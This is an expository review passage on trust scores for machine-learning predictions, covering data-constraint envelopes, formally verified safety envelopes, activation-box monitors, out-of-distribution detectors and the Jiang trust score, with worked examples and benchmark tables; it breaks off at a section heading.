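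A safe input can still get a wrong prediction. For example, if the training inputs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 3) have labels 1, 2 and 3, every linear function that fits them predicts 4 for the input (0, 4), so that input is safe. But if the true relation isn't linear, or has changed since training, that prediction can be wrong.

### What the experiments measured

The flight-delay model was a linear regression trained on flights from 2008. For their main test, Fariha and colleagues learned constraints from the same daytime flights without using the delays. They then compared constraint violations with the model's prediction errors on new flights.

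| Flights | Average violation | Mean absolute error (min) |
|---|---|---|
| Training, daytime | 0.02% | 18.95 |
| New, daytime | 0.02% | 18.89 |
| New, overnight | 27.68% | 80.54 |
| New, mixed | 8.87% | 38.60 |

The violation is far higher for the flights on which the model fails. The mixed row adds no separate evidence, because both its figures match a weighted average of the two rows above it with 32% overnight flights. The result therefore rests on a contrast between two groups. The researchers identified overnight flights by checking whether the arrival time was earlier than the departure time, and that one-line rule would separate the groups perfectly. The value of the constraints is that they captured this relation without anyone pointing it out.

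The relation breaks because of an unusual flaw in the table, which contains no arrival dates. The overnight flight's value of −1438 is two minutes off a full day (1,440 minutes). With dates included, the relation would hold to within two minutes, and the regression would probably do much better too. Catching a flaw like this is useful, but easier than catching a new kind of borrower whose application satisfies all the old relations.

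The constraints do little to show an airline which daytime forecasts to doubt. Almost all daytime flights have violations near zero, yet the model's forecasts for them are off by an average of 19 minutes.

An envelope can thus flag likely errors accurately but still rank predictions poorly by their risk of error. Suppose a lender's model makes 1,000 predictions and 100 are wrong. The envelope flags 30 of them, 20 of which are wrong. Flagged predictions therefore have an error rate of 67%, compared with 10% overall, so they deserve attention. But the 970 unflagged predictions still have an error rate of 8.2%, and if the envelope only flags or passes predictions, its AUROC for detecting errors is just 0.59.

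Fariha and colleagues examined individual predictions in one chart, which orders 1,000 flights from the mixed set by violation. All the flights with high violations had high errors, and a few with low violations did too. The researchers report no AUROC and no curve of error rate against acceptance rate. Daltayanni, in *Reproducibility Report for ACM SIGMOD 2021 Paper*, reran the original code on the original data and got the same results, which confirms the calculations but doesn't test the method on new data.

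The other main result is a correlation of 0.99 between violation and loss of accuracy. The data came from motion sensors at six places on the bodies of 15 people. A classifier learned to tell who was wearing the sensors from recordings of people lying, sitting and standing. The researchers then tested it on sets of recordings with a growing share of walking and running. The average violation and the drop in accuracy both rose with that share.

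That correlation would be close to 1 for almost any score that differs between the two groups of activities. If a share $q$ of the recordings comes from walking and running, then

$$\text{average violation} = v_0 + q\,(v_1 - v_0)$$

$$\text{average accuracy drop} = a_0 + q\,(a_1 - a_0)$$

where the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the sedentary and the mobile group. Both are straight lines in $q$. If both rise, they are perfectly correlated apart from sampling noise, no matter how the score ranks the recordings within each group. Imagine a classifier that is right on 90 of 100 sedentary recordings and 85 of 100 mobile ones, and a score that only tells the groups apart. Across mixtures, its correlation with accuracy would be nearly perfect. Its AUROC for errors would be 0.56, barely better than chance.

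In a variation, the researchers mixed walking and running into the training data. Violations fell and the classifier became more accurate, with a correlation of 0.82. So the constraints loosen as the training data become more varied. Constraints learned from one activity can also fit another. Recordings of standing had an average violation of 0.01 under constraints learned from walking, while recordings of walking scored 0.56 under constraints learned from standing. Fariha and colleagues explain this difference by noting that a person who walks also stands for brief moments.

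They also used average violations to measure how far whole batches drift in 16 artificial data streams. In one stream, four classes swap positions while the overall distribution of inputs hardly changes. The constraints detected this because the method had learned a separate set for each class. A deployed classifier could not use them this way, because the true class of a new point is not yet known. Constraints on the inputs alone miss concept shift, as does any other score that does not use new labels.

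### Envelopes with proofs

Another line of work derives the envelope from explicit assumptions. In *Towards proving runtime properties of data-driven systems using safety envelopes*, Breese, Kopsaftopoulos and Varela (2019) introduced the *formal safety envelope*, which ties each proved property of a system to the assumptions it needs. A program running alongside the system can then report which properties currently hold. Their example was a system that uses sensors in an aircraft wing to detect a stall, the loss of lift that can occur when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle.

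Cruz-Camacho, Amer and colleagues worked out this example in *Formal Safety Envelopes for Provably Accurate State Classification by Data-Driven Flight Models*. Their data came from 266 wind-tunnel experiments, each with its own airspeed and wing angle. For each of these flight states $\theta$, they modeled the energy $x$ of the wing's vibrations as normally distributed with mean $\mu_\theta$ and standard deviation $\sigma_\theta$. They used airflow simulations, supported by measurements of the forces on the wing, to identify which states were stalls.

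A reading lies inside their envelope if it passes two tests. The first, *z-predictability*, requires that at least one known flight state could plausibly have produced the reading:

$$\mu_\theta - z\sigma_\theta < x < \mu_\theta + z\sigma_\theta \quad\text{for some } \theta$$

The second, *τ-confidence*, requires that the probability of a stall given $x$ be at least $\tau$ or at most $1 - \tau$. If all flight states are equally likely, that probability is

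$$P(\text{stall} \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{\theta \text{ is a stall}} p_\theta(x)}{\sum_{\theta} p_\theta(x)}$$

where $p_\theta$ is the density of state $\theta$. A reading that fails either test gets neither answer.

Each test can reject readings that the other accepts. Suppose there are only two states. Normal flight gives readings with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a stall gives readings with mean 3 and standard deviation 1.4. At a reading of 1.5, the probability of a stall is about 55%, so with $\tau = 0.9$ the reading fails the confidence test. At a reading of 12, the probability of a stall is practically 100%, so the reading passes the confidence test. But it is more than six standard deviations from either mean, so with $z = 4$ it fails the first test. A ReLU network can similarly assign almost 100% probability to a prediction for an input far from its training data.

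Cruz-Camacho and colleagues checked their theorems with Agda, software that verifies each step of a proof. They proved, for example, that a reading is in the envelope exactly when it passes both tests, and that for a single sensor the first test reduces to the interval above. They then generated a program from the verified definitions, which protects strongly against programming mistakes. The program reads a stream of numbers and reports whether each is z-predictable.

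The proofs assume that the wing's readings in each state follow a normal distribution, and according to the paper, the guarantees hold only if the statistical assumptions do. The accuracy and error figures are also calculated from the fitted distributions, not by counting right and wrong answers on new readings. If ice on the wing changed its vibrations, both the envelope and its estimated error rate could be wrong even if the proofs are valid.

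The envelope shows where information is missing. At an airspeed of 6 metres per second, a vibration sensor reading of 1 probably means a stall, while at 20 metres per second it probably means normal flight. When the researchers left out the airspeed and set $z = 2$ and $\tau = 0.99$, the envelope excluded all readings from about 1 to about 12, a range in which a single vibration sensor isn't enough to distinguish a stall from normal flight.

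### Boxes around a network's neurons

Linear constraints on raw inputs cannot capture curved relations. If the training points are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, their projection onto any direction has a standard deviation of about 0.71 and bounds at about ±2.8. The centre of the circle and a point at twice the radius both satisfy these bounds, although neither is near any training point. Fariha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss such relations and suggest a nonlinear version, which they did not test.

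A neural network already transforms its inputs in nonlinear ways, so one can draw the envelope around the values inside the network instead, as Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling did in 2020. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) describes their method. The method records the activations of one layer, which are the values its neurons take, for all training examples. It divides the examples of each class into clusters and forms a box for each cluster from the lowest and highest value of every neuron. When the network assigns a new input to a class, the method flags the input if its activations fall outside all of that class's boxes.

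Each box bounds the neurons one at a time, so it ignores the relations between them, which are what made the flight constraint sharp. Splitting each class into clusters partly compensates, because several small boxes can follow a slanted or curved cloud more closely than one large box. A box can also correspond to a complicated region of inputs. In a ReLU network, if a box allows $n$ of its neurons to be either positive or negative, that region can break into up to $2^n$ pieces.

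The 2020 monitor only accepts or rejects. Yahiaoui and colleagues turn it into a graded score and extend it to several layers. In image networks, they summarise each channel, a group of neurons that look for the same pattern across the image, by its lowest value, its highest value and the fraction of places where it is active. If $\phi_i(x)$ are the monitored values and $[L_{b,i}, U_{b,i}]$ is the range of value $i$ in box $b$, the anomaly score for class $k$ is

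$$A(x, k) = \min_{b \in B_k}\ \#\{\,i : \phi_i(x) \notin [L_{b,i}, U_{b,i}]\,\}$$

where $B_k$ is the set of boxes for that class. In words, it is the number of ranges the input breaks in the box that fits it best. A variant adds up how far the values fall outside instead of counting them.

The score for the predicted class is unreliable when the classifier hesitates between classes, so they also average the scores using the classifier's own probabilities $p_k$:

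$$\text{Agg}(x) = \sum_k p_k\,A(x, k)$$

If an input breaks 1 range for a class with probability 0.6 and 6 ranges for a class with probability 0.4, its probability-weighted average is 3. This average combines the envelope with the model's confidence in a single number.

Yahiaoui and colleagues tested how well the scores separate images that resemble the training data from images from other collections. The training collections were CIFAR-100, its ten-class counterpart CIFAR-10, and ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The table gives a convolutional network's AUROC on this task for softmax confidence, the count for the predicted class, and the average over classes.

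| Training images | Other images | Softmax confidence | Box count | Averaged box count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | very different | 0.907 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| CIFAR-10 | similar | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-100 | very different | 0.778 | 0.880 | 0.887 |
| CIFAR-100 | similar | 0.803 | 0.775 | 0.800 |
| ImageNet | very different | 0.852 | 0.918 | 0.951 |
| ImageNet | similar | 0.760 | 0.755 | 0.786 |

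The boxes clearly beat confidence when the other images were very different. When the images were similar, the plain count did worse than confidence on the two collections with many classes. With averaging, it matched confidence on CIFAR-100 and beat it on ImageNet. SCALE, another existing method, adjusts the network's activations and did better still on ImageNet, with scores of 0.965 for very different images and 0.814 for similar ones.

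Adding earlier layers, which respond to simple features such as edges and colours, raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.925 to 0.955 for images very different from the training data. On CIFAR-100, the same change lowered the AUROC from 0.796 to 0.762 for images similar to the training data. These images share its simple features, so bounds on those features add mostly noise.

The method also rescales most of the monitored values to a standard length, which makes the boxes less sensitive to changes in overall size. If an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, as in the ReLU theorem, the rescaled values eventually almost stop changing. An input a thousand times too large may then look no more unusual than one ten times too large.

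These AUROCs measure how well the score separates image collections, not right predictions from wrong ones. If the network mistakes an ordinary CIFAR-10 cat for a dog, a score that marks the image as familiar still counts as a success.

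## Does an out-of-distribution flag mean the prediction is wrong?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how unfamiliar an input is and flags it if the score passes a threshold. The box counts are one such score. A flag suggests that the input did not come from the training distribution, but the model's prediction may still be correct.

Whether a flagged prediction is wrong depends partly on how the input differs from the training data. Under *semantic shift*, the input belongs to a class that the model never learned, so every answer it can give is wrong. Under *covariate shift*, the correct answer is still among the model's options, but the input looks different, for example because a photograph is blurred or a scan comes from another machine. Researchers also call inputs *near-OOD* if they resemble the training data and *far-OOD* if they look very different.

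### Three measures of unfamiliarity

Many detectors use a network's *features*, the list of values $h(x)$ that it computes just before the raw scores. To use the *Mahalanobis distance*, one runs the training examples through the network and averages the features of each class $c$ to get a centre $\mu_c$. One also estimates the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the features vary around these centres and how they vary together. The score of a new input is its squared distance to the nearest centre:

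$$M(x) = \min_c\,(h(x) - \mu_c)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x) - \mu_c)$$

The inverse of $\Sigma$ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features varied little. Suppose a single class is centred at (0, 0) and has two features, each with variance 1, whose correlation is 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the centre in ordinary distance, but their scores are about 4.2 and 80. The second point scores higher because it breaks the features' usual pattern of rising and falling together, much as the overnight flight broke the usual relation between departure, arrival and duration.

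This distance works best if each class forms a single, roughly oval cloud. In *phepy*, Krumbiegel, Tyree and colleagues (2026) visualized several detectors on toy data. The Mahalanobis distance did very well when the training points lay along a line and failed when they lay along a wavy circle. It also failed on ten-dimensional data in which one feature never varied, although any other value of that feature should have been flagged. The researchers attribute this failure to the number of dimensions. Another possible cause is that a feature with zero variance leaves $\Sigma$ without an inverse, and a common workaround drops that direction.

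The *distance to the k-th nearest training feature* assumes no particular shape. One measures the distance from $h(x)$ to the features of every training example, sorts the distances and takes the $k$-th smallest:

$$D_k(x) = \|h(x) - h_{(k)}\|$$

Here $h_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest training example. Suppose the five smallest distances are 0.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. With $k = 1$, one stray example makes the input look familiar, while $k = 5$ gives a distance of 2.2. The score ignores the neighbours' classes, which the Jiang trust score uses.

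The *energy score* needs only the raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$:

$$E(x) = -\log\left(e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}\right)$$

Higher energy means a less familiar input. The loan applicant with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 has an energy of −2.41, while one with scores of −8, −9 and −10 has an energy of 7.59. Softmax confidence is 0.67 for both. But the problem with ReLU networks also affects energy. If the top raw score keeps growing as an input moves away from the training data, the energy keeps falling and the input looks increasingly familiar.

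Each of these scores needs a threshold. A user with no unfamiliar examples can set it so that 95% of held-out familiar inputs pass, which means accepting false flags on the other 5%.

### The best possible detector

Suppose a lender somehow knew the density of familiar inputs, $p_{\text{id}}(x)$, and that of unfamiliar ones, $p_{\text{ood}}(x)$. Every region of inputs it flags catches some share of the unfamiliar inputs and costs some share of the familiar ones. To catch the most for a given cost, it should flag inputs in descending order of

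$$r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)}$$

This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result on statistical tests. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) applies it to OOD detection. The following example uses three invented kinds of loan application.

| Application | Share of familiar inputs | Share of unfamiliar inputs | Ratio | Model's error rate |
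|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 70% | 10% | 0.14 | 2% |
| Self-employed | 25% | 30% | 1.2 | 20% |
| Income from abroad | 5% | 60% | 12 | 4% |

A lender that tolerates flags on 5% of familiar inputs should flag all applications with income from abroad, which catches 60% of the unfamiliar ones. This choice doesn't depend on the last column, so retraining the model could change every number there without changing the best OOD detector. If the lender wanted to find errors, it would start with the self-employed. As Paplhám and colleagues explain, the best rule for limiting errors ranks predictions by their expected loss. When answers are simply right or wrong, the expected loss is the chance of being wrong.

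In practice $p_{\text{ood}}$ is unknown, so many detectors flag inputs where $p_{\text{id}}$ is low. This can be a poor substitute for the ratio $p_{\text{ood}}/p_{\text{id}}$. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which each input is a single number. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution with mean 2, both with variance 1, so the ratio is $e^{2x-2}$. An input of −3 is rarer in the training data than an input of 2, so a density detector ranks it as more suspect, even though the ratio is 0.0003 at −3 and 7.4 at 2. Ranking inputs by low density gives an AUROC of about 0.86 for telling the two groups apart, while ranking by the ratio gives 0.92.

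Now suppose the unfamiliar inputs had a mean of −2 instead. The training data would be the same, but the best detector would flag low numbers rather than high ones. No method that learns from familiar inputs alone can reach 0.92 in both cases.

Fang, Li and Liu (2024) study such limits in general in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. In this kind of theory, a task is learnable if some algorithm, given enough training data, gets close to the best result the allowed detectors can achieve, for every distribution in a given family. They derive a condition that any learnable OOD problem must satisfy, and use it to prove that detection cannot be learned in several settings. They also find that some of the conditions behind these theorems may not hold in practice, and give theoretical support for some existing detectors. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution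 (OOD) Detection* (2025) reaches more positive results in several cases by letting the amount of training data needed depend on the distribution. So a detector can work, but only if the unfamiliar inputs that may turn up are restricted in some way.

### Unfamiliar but right, familiar but wrong

Even a perfect out-of-distribution detector would be an imperfect trust score. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions, and the detector correctly identifies 900 of the inputs as familiar and flags the other 100.

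| | Right | Wrong | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 855 | 45 | 900 | 5% |
| Flagged | 70 | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| All | 925 | 75 | 1,000 | 7.5% |

Flagged predictions are six times as likely to be wrong as unflagged ones, but 70% of flagged predictions are correct. The flags also catch only 30 of the 75 errors (40%). The detector separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs perfectly (AUROC 1), but its AUROC for separating wrong predictions from correct ones is only 0.66.

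Whether this is good enough depends on how much a check costs. Reviewing all 100 flagged cases finds 30 errors, or about one for every three checks. Reviewing cases at random would take about 13 checks to find each error. But if the lender accepts all the unflagged predictions without review, one in 20 of them will be wrong.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should be judged by the errors it catches. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right, and call detecting all other inputs *out-of-model-scope* detection. The scope is specific to each model, and labelled test data show whether an input is inside it. The boundary of the training distribution is much vaguer. When Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 photographs step by step, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then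 55.2%, then 37.9%. There is no obvious step at which the photographs become out-of-distribution, and after the first step the network is still right about four times out of five.

Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector, using their knowledge of which collection each image came from. They paired each of three familiar image collections with nine unfamiliar sets and tested two network designs. When the unfamiliar images belonged to new classes, every flagged prediction was wrong, because the network had no correct class to choose. But in at least half of those experiments, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, and all the missed errors were on familiar images. With altered images, such as blurred ones, it missed more errors and also flagged many correct predictions.

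The 7% depends heavily on the mix of inputs. Suppose a network misclassifies 500 of 10,000 familiar images. If 10,000 images of new classes also arrive, a perfect out-of-distribution detector flags 10,000 of the 10,500 errors, or 95%. If only 100 arrive, it flags 100 of 600, or 17%. In a deployment where unfamiliar inputs are rare, most errors may be on familiar ones.

Choosing a trust score by its OOD results can also mean choosing the wrong one. Of the six monitors that Guérin and colleagues compared, the box monitor caught the largest share of errors, but this advantage was not visible in the OOD results. Fitting its boxes only to training images that the network classified correctly raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, while precision stayed near 68%.

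Paplhám and colleagues found a similar mismatch among 14 methods of estimating a model's uncertainty. They used about fifty human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image to estimate *regret*, the part of a model's expected loss that the best possible predictor would avoid. They ranked the methods on identifying regret and on detecting unfamiliar images. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.18 for near-OOD images and 0.04 for far-OOD ones. The regret rankings from two training runs had a correlation of 0.93, so chance differences between runs don't explain the mismatch. The rankings agreed better on another task, estimating ages from photographs of faces, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.47.

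### Differences missing from the features

Li, Lu and colleagues also object that measures based on a classifier's features or raw scores often fail even to identify unfamiliar inputs, because training doesn't require the network to represent the relevant differences. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, a task that didn't require it to tell cats from dogs. When they then showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis distance separated them from the familiar images with an AUROC of just 0.537.

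Li, Lu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images to find out how much of the problem lies in the features themselves. An ordinary detector never has the advantage of training on the unfamiliar images. Even with the largest network's features, the classifier's AUROC was below 0.95 on the hardest unfamiliar images, where 1 is perfect. The researchers treat this shortfall as a limit on every feature-based detector, although a nonlinear classifier might do somewhat better.

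Irrelevant differences can also hide useful ones. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions in feature space raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the directions that worked best for one collection made detection worse on others.

Scores based on the raw outputs have another weakness as OOD detectors, because they measure uncertainty about which known class is correct. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a network's outputs for them don't clearly favor one class. These scores distinguished such familiar photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. That is poor OOD detection, but a trust score should be low for an ambiguous photograph because the predicted label may well be wrong.

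One of the language experiments by Li, Lu and colleagues has the same ambiguity. A model learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They set a threshold that 95% of familiar sentence pairs passed, and more than 95% of pairs from a different collection, SNLI, also passed. They count this as a failure of detection. But SNLI poses the same task with the same three possible answers, so the model may have been right about many of those pairs. They don't report how often it was.

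Training a network to recognise unfamiliar inputs can help, but it can also make the network less accurate on familiar classes. In *outlier exposure*, the network is trained to make low-confidence predictions on a set of sample outliers. This improved a CIFAR-10 network's detection of most new classes, but cut its accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by over 10%. Another method adds an extra class for everything unfamiliar. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

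### Errors that confidence misses

None of this makes unfamiliarity useless for judging trust. Let $u$ be the probability that an input is unfamiliar, and let $e_{\text{fam}}$ and $e_{\text{unf}}$ be the model's chances of error on this input in each case. Then

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid x) = (1 - u)\,e_{\text{fam}} + u\,e_{\text{unf}}$$

A well-calibrated confidence estimates only the model's accuracy on familiar inputs, because calibration uses familiar data. Suppose the confidence is 0.90 and the probability that the input is unfamiliar is 0.5. If unfamiliar inputs belong to new classes, the model gets all of them wrong, and the chance of error is 55%, not 10%. If they are brighter photographs on which the model errs 15% of the time, the chance of error is 12.5%. A flag therefore matters most when unfamiliar inputs are common and the model often gets them wrong.

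A model can be more confident on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. For *OpenMIBOOD*, a collection of medical benchmarks, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a network to identify instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery. Its average confidence was 79% when it predicted "grasper" on familiar images, and 94% when it made the same prediction on images of robotic instruments in kidney operations on pigs. Scores based on the network's outputs had an average AUROC of 0.34 on the pig images, which means they tended to rate the unfamiliar images as more familiar than the familiar ones. A user who relied on confidence alone would have accepted many of the predictions that most needed checking.

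The proposal by Li, Sha and colleagues to combine confidence with an OOD score addresses this case. Their rule accepts a prediction only if both scores pass their own thresholds:

$$s_{\text{OOD}}(x) \ge \tau_{\text{OOD}} \quad\text{and}\quad s_{\text{ID}}(x) \ge \tau_{\text{ID}}$$

Here a high $s_{\text{OOD}}$ means the input is familiar, and $s_{\text{ID}}$ is the confidence. If $u$ and the two error rates were known, one threshold on the overall chance of error would be enough. When they aren't known, two thresholds are a practical substitute.

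They evaluate the rule on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images, and count every accepted unfamiliar image as an error. Their DS-F1 measure (DS stands for "double scoring") is the highest F1 score that any pair of thresholds achieves. DS-AURC is the lowest error rate achievable at each share of familiar images accepted, averaged over all shares. The table gives DS-AURC for the three detectors described above, each combined with softmax confidence, on networks trained to classify CIFAR-100 and ImageNet images.

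| Score | CIFAR-100, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 20.3% | 36.8% | 24.1% | 9.8% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 20.2% | 35.5% | 22.6% | 7.7% |
| With k-th neighbour distance | 19.7% | 33.5% | 22.9% | 7.9% |
| With energy | 19.8% | 34.2% | 24.1% | 9.8% |

On ImageNet's far-OOD images, adding the Mahalanobis distance removed about a fifth of the average error. Used alone, the distance did slightly worse than confidence on those images, at 9.9%, and much worse on CIFAR-100's far-OOD images, at 46.5%. So a weak trust score can still be a useful second check, though energy added almost nothing on ImageNet.

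Double scoring can't do worse than confidence alone on these measures, because a user can always set $\tau_{\text{OOD}}$ so low that every input passes. The measures also use the thresholds that work best on the test labels. Li, Sha and colleagues ran a fairer test by fixing the thresholds beforehand. They used CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data for choosing thresholds, and handwritten digits as the unfamiliar data for the final test. Their OOD score was ReAct, which caps the network's largest activations before computing a score.

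| Rule | F1 with thresholds fixed beforehand | F1 with the best thresholds for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct alone | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

Using both scores still gave a higher F1 than ReAct alone, but only by 1.1 points on a scale from 0 to 100, while the wrong thresholds lowered the combined rule's F1 by 5.9 points. A lender or hospital that doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs to expect may therefore gain less from a second score than it loses by setting the thresholds wrong.

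### From photographs to medical scans

The choice of detector also depends on the setting. Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 detectors on microscope images of tumour tissue, the gallbladder videos, and brain scans for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease. The table gives the AUROC for separating familiar images from near-OOD ones, which included images of other tumour types, other instruments, and brains with strokes or tumours.

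| Detector | Tissue | Surgery | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.559 | 0.502 | 0.535 |
| Energy | 0.569 | 0.402 | 0.494 |
| k-th neighbour distance | 0.616 | 0.554 | 0.977 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.632 | 0.765 | 0.962 |
| Mahalanobis distance, several layers | 0.918 | 0.971 | 0.995 |

On the three medical tasks, detectors that use the network's features generally did better than those that use only its outputs, whereas outputs tend to work better on natural photographs. SCALE, the method that beat the box counts on ImageNet, averaged only 0.60 across the medical tasks. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and belong to fewer classes, so the features of each class may form tighter clusters, but they did not test this explanation.

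Gutbrod and colleagues warn that the excellent result in the last row may mislead. This version of the detector combines distances from all the network's intermediate layers, with weights tuned on both familiar and unfamiliar examples. The simple features in the early layers change with the scanner or the staining of the tissue. The detector separated unfamiliar tissue from familiar tissue almost perfectly when the species, tumour type, scanner and laboratory all differed from the training data, but did much worse when the tumour type differed and the scanner and laboratory were the same. A hospital worried about an unfamiliar disease on its own scanner would therefore get much less help than it might expect from the averages.

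Surgical smoke causes the opposite difficulty. The detectors struggled to flag video frames with moderate smoke, which often left the instruments uncovered. The network's task was to name the instrument, so it may have classified many of those frames correctly. Gutbrod and colleagues want detectors to flag such changes anyway, because small medical training sets make it risky to assume that a network will classify the changed images correctly. Other benchmarks group altered images of known classes with the familiar ones, so the same flag can count as a success in one benchmark and a false alarm in another. Comparing the flags with the network's mistakes would show which flags were useful, but the medical results report the network's performance only on familiar test images.

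## Do similar training examples support the prediction?

A credit officer who doubts a prediction can look up what happened to the past applicants who most resembled the new one. If nearly all of them repaid, that supports a prediction of repayment. Out-of-distribution scores such as the distance to the k-th nearest training feature vector don't use these outcomes.

### The Jiang trust score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed a score that compares the predicted class with its closest rival. To prepare the data, one finds, for every training example, the smallest radius that takes in $k$ examples of its own class. One then drops the fraction $\alpha$ of each class with the largest radii, since these isolated points may be outliers. If $H_c$ is the set of remaining examples of class $c$, and $d(x, H_c)$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest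 of them, the score is

$$\xi(x) = \frac{\min_{c \neq f(x)} d(x, H_c)}{d(x, H_{f(x)})}$$

Suppose a model predicts that an applicant will repay. The nearest past default is 3.0 away and the nearest repaid loan is 1.5 away, so the score is 3.0 / 1.5 = 2.0. A score below 1 is a warning, because it means another class is closer than the predicted one.

Dropping isolated examples can change the score a lot. For example, suppose one borrower repaid although everyone like her defaulted. A new applicant is at distance 0.5 from her, 1.0 from the nearest default and 4.0 from the next repaid loan. A prediction of repayment scores 1.0/0.5 = 2.0 with her loan in the data and 1.0/4.0 = 0.25 without it. Filtering out isolated examples may also remove valid members of a small group, such as the few self-employed borrowers who repaid.

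The ratio does not show whether an input is far from all the training examples. If the nearest default is 300 away and the nearest repaid loan is 150 away, the score is again 2.0. This can happen only if that repaid loan is at least 150 away from every default. If every repaid loan has a default within 5 units, an applicant whose nearest repaid loan is 150 away is at most 155 from a default, and the score is at most 1.03. Very distant inputs therefore often score close to 1, but so do ordinary borderline cases.

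Subtracting the distances doesn't help catch distant inputs. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) includes a baseline for robot controllers that subtracts the distance to stored failures from the distance to stored successes. For the two applicants above, the gaps between the distances are 1.5 and 150, so the distant applicant looks a hundred times more clear-cut. To catch such inputs, a user should check the distance to the predicted class separately.

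### Agreement with the best possible classifier

Jiang and colleagues prove a theorem about the *Bayes-optimal classifier* $h^*$, which always picks the most probable class given the input. Let $M_c$ be the true dense region of class $c$, which $H_c$ estimates. The main assumption is that for some margin $\gamma$, and for every input,

$$\frac{d(x, M_i)}{d(x, M_j)} < 1 - \gamma \quad\Rightarrow\quad P(y = i \mid x) > P(y = j \mid x)$$

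Under the theorem, if an input is clearly closer to one class's dense region than to another's, the closer class is the more probable one. The theorem also assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution and that every class occurs in it. Each class must lie on a smooth surface, apart from a share of noise smaller than $\alpha$. The surface may have far fewer dimensions than the input space, and the class's density must behave regularly at the edge of the dense region.

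With enough data, the following then holds with high probability for all inputs and all classifiers at once, apart from a correction for estimation error:

$$\xi(x) < 1 - \gamma \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \neq h^*(x), \qquad \xi(x) > \frac{1}{1 - \gamma} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = h^*(x)$$

With $\gamma = 0.2$, a score below 0.8 means the model disagrees with the best classifier, and a score above 1.25 means it agrees. The theorem doesn't cover scores in between.

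A prediction can agree with the best classifier and still be wrong. If 45% of a group of similar applicants default, the best classifier predicts repayment for all of them and is wrong about 45% of them. Jiang and colleagues therefore present the score as a way to detect unreasonable decisions rather than all errors. The main assumption also has to hold far from the training data, where nobody can check it.

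The amount of data needed grows quickly with the dimension $d$ of the surface. One term in the bound on the estimation error shrinks as $n^{-1/(2d)}$, where $n$ is the number of examples. Ignoring constants, 10,000 examples reduce this term to 0.1 when $d = 2$, but only to 0.79 when $d = 20$. Reaching 0.1 in 20 dimensions would take $10^{40}$ examples. This is a worst-case bound, so the score may do better in practice.

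### Better on tables than on images

Jiang and colleagues trained a neural network, a random forest and a logistic regression on each of five small datasets from the UCI repository, a standard public collection. At each threshold for accepting predictions, they measured how often accepted predictions were right and rejected ones were wrong. The trust score consistently outperformed the model's own confidence. It also outperformed a ratio of the distances to the two closest classes that ignored the model's predicted class. On images of digits from one of these datasets, the advantage over confidence shrank as they trained the network longer and it became more accurate.

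On four larger image collections, the score gave little or no improvement. The result on CIFAR-100, where the network was right on 70.5% of test images, was "essentially a negative result". The researchers computed distances between the network's internal features, in some cases compressed to 20 dimensions, and did not remove isolated examples. They write in their literature review that later layers generally work better, but the choice of layer made little difference in these tests.

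In NeurIPS's reviews of *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (2018), one reviewer suspected that the paper's score was "highly dependent on the geometry space". The reviewer also asked how the score compared with using the modified nearest-neighbour classifier to make the predictions, and pointed out that a score in the 90th percentile does not mean a 90% chance of being right.

Later papers raised other problems. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020) objects that finding nearest neighbours in large datasets takes a lot of computation and memory. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) objects that the ratio is a fixed formula and replaces it with a learned function of the neighbourhood.

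### Which applicants are similar?

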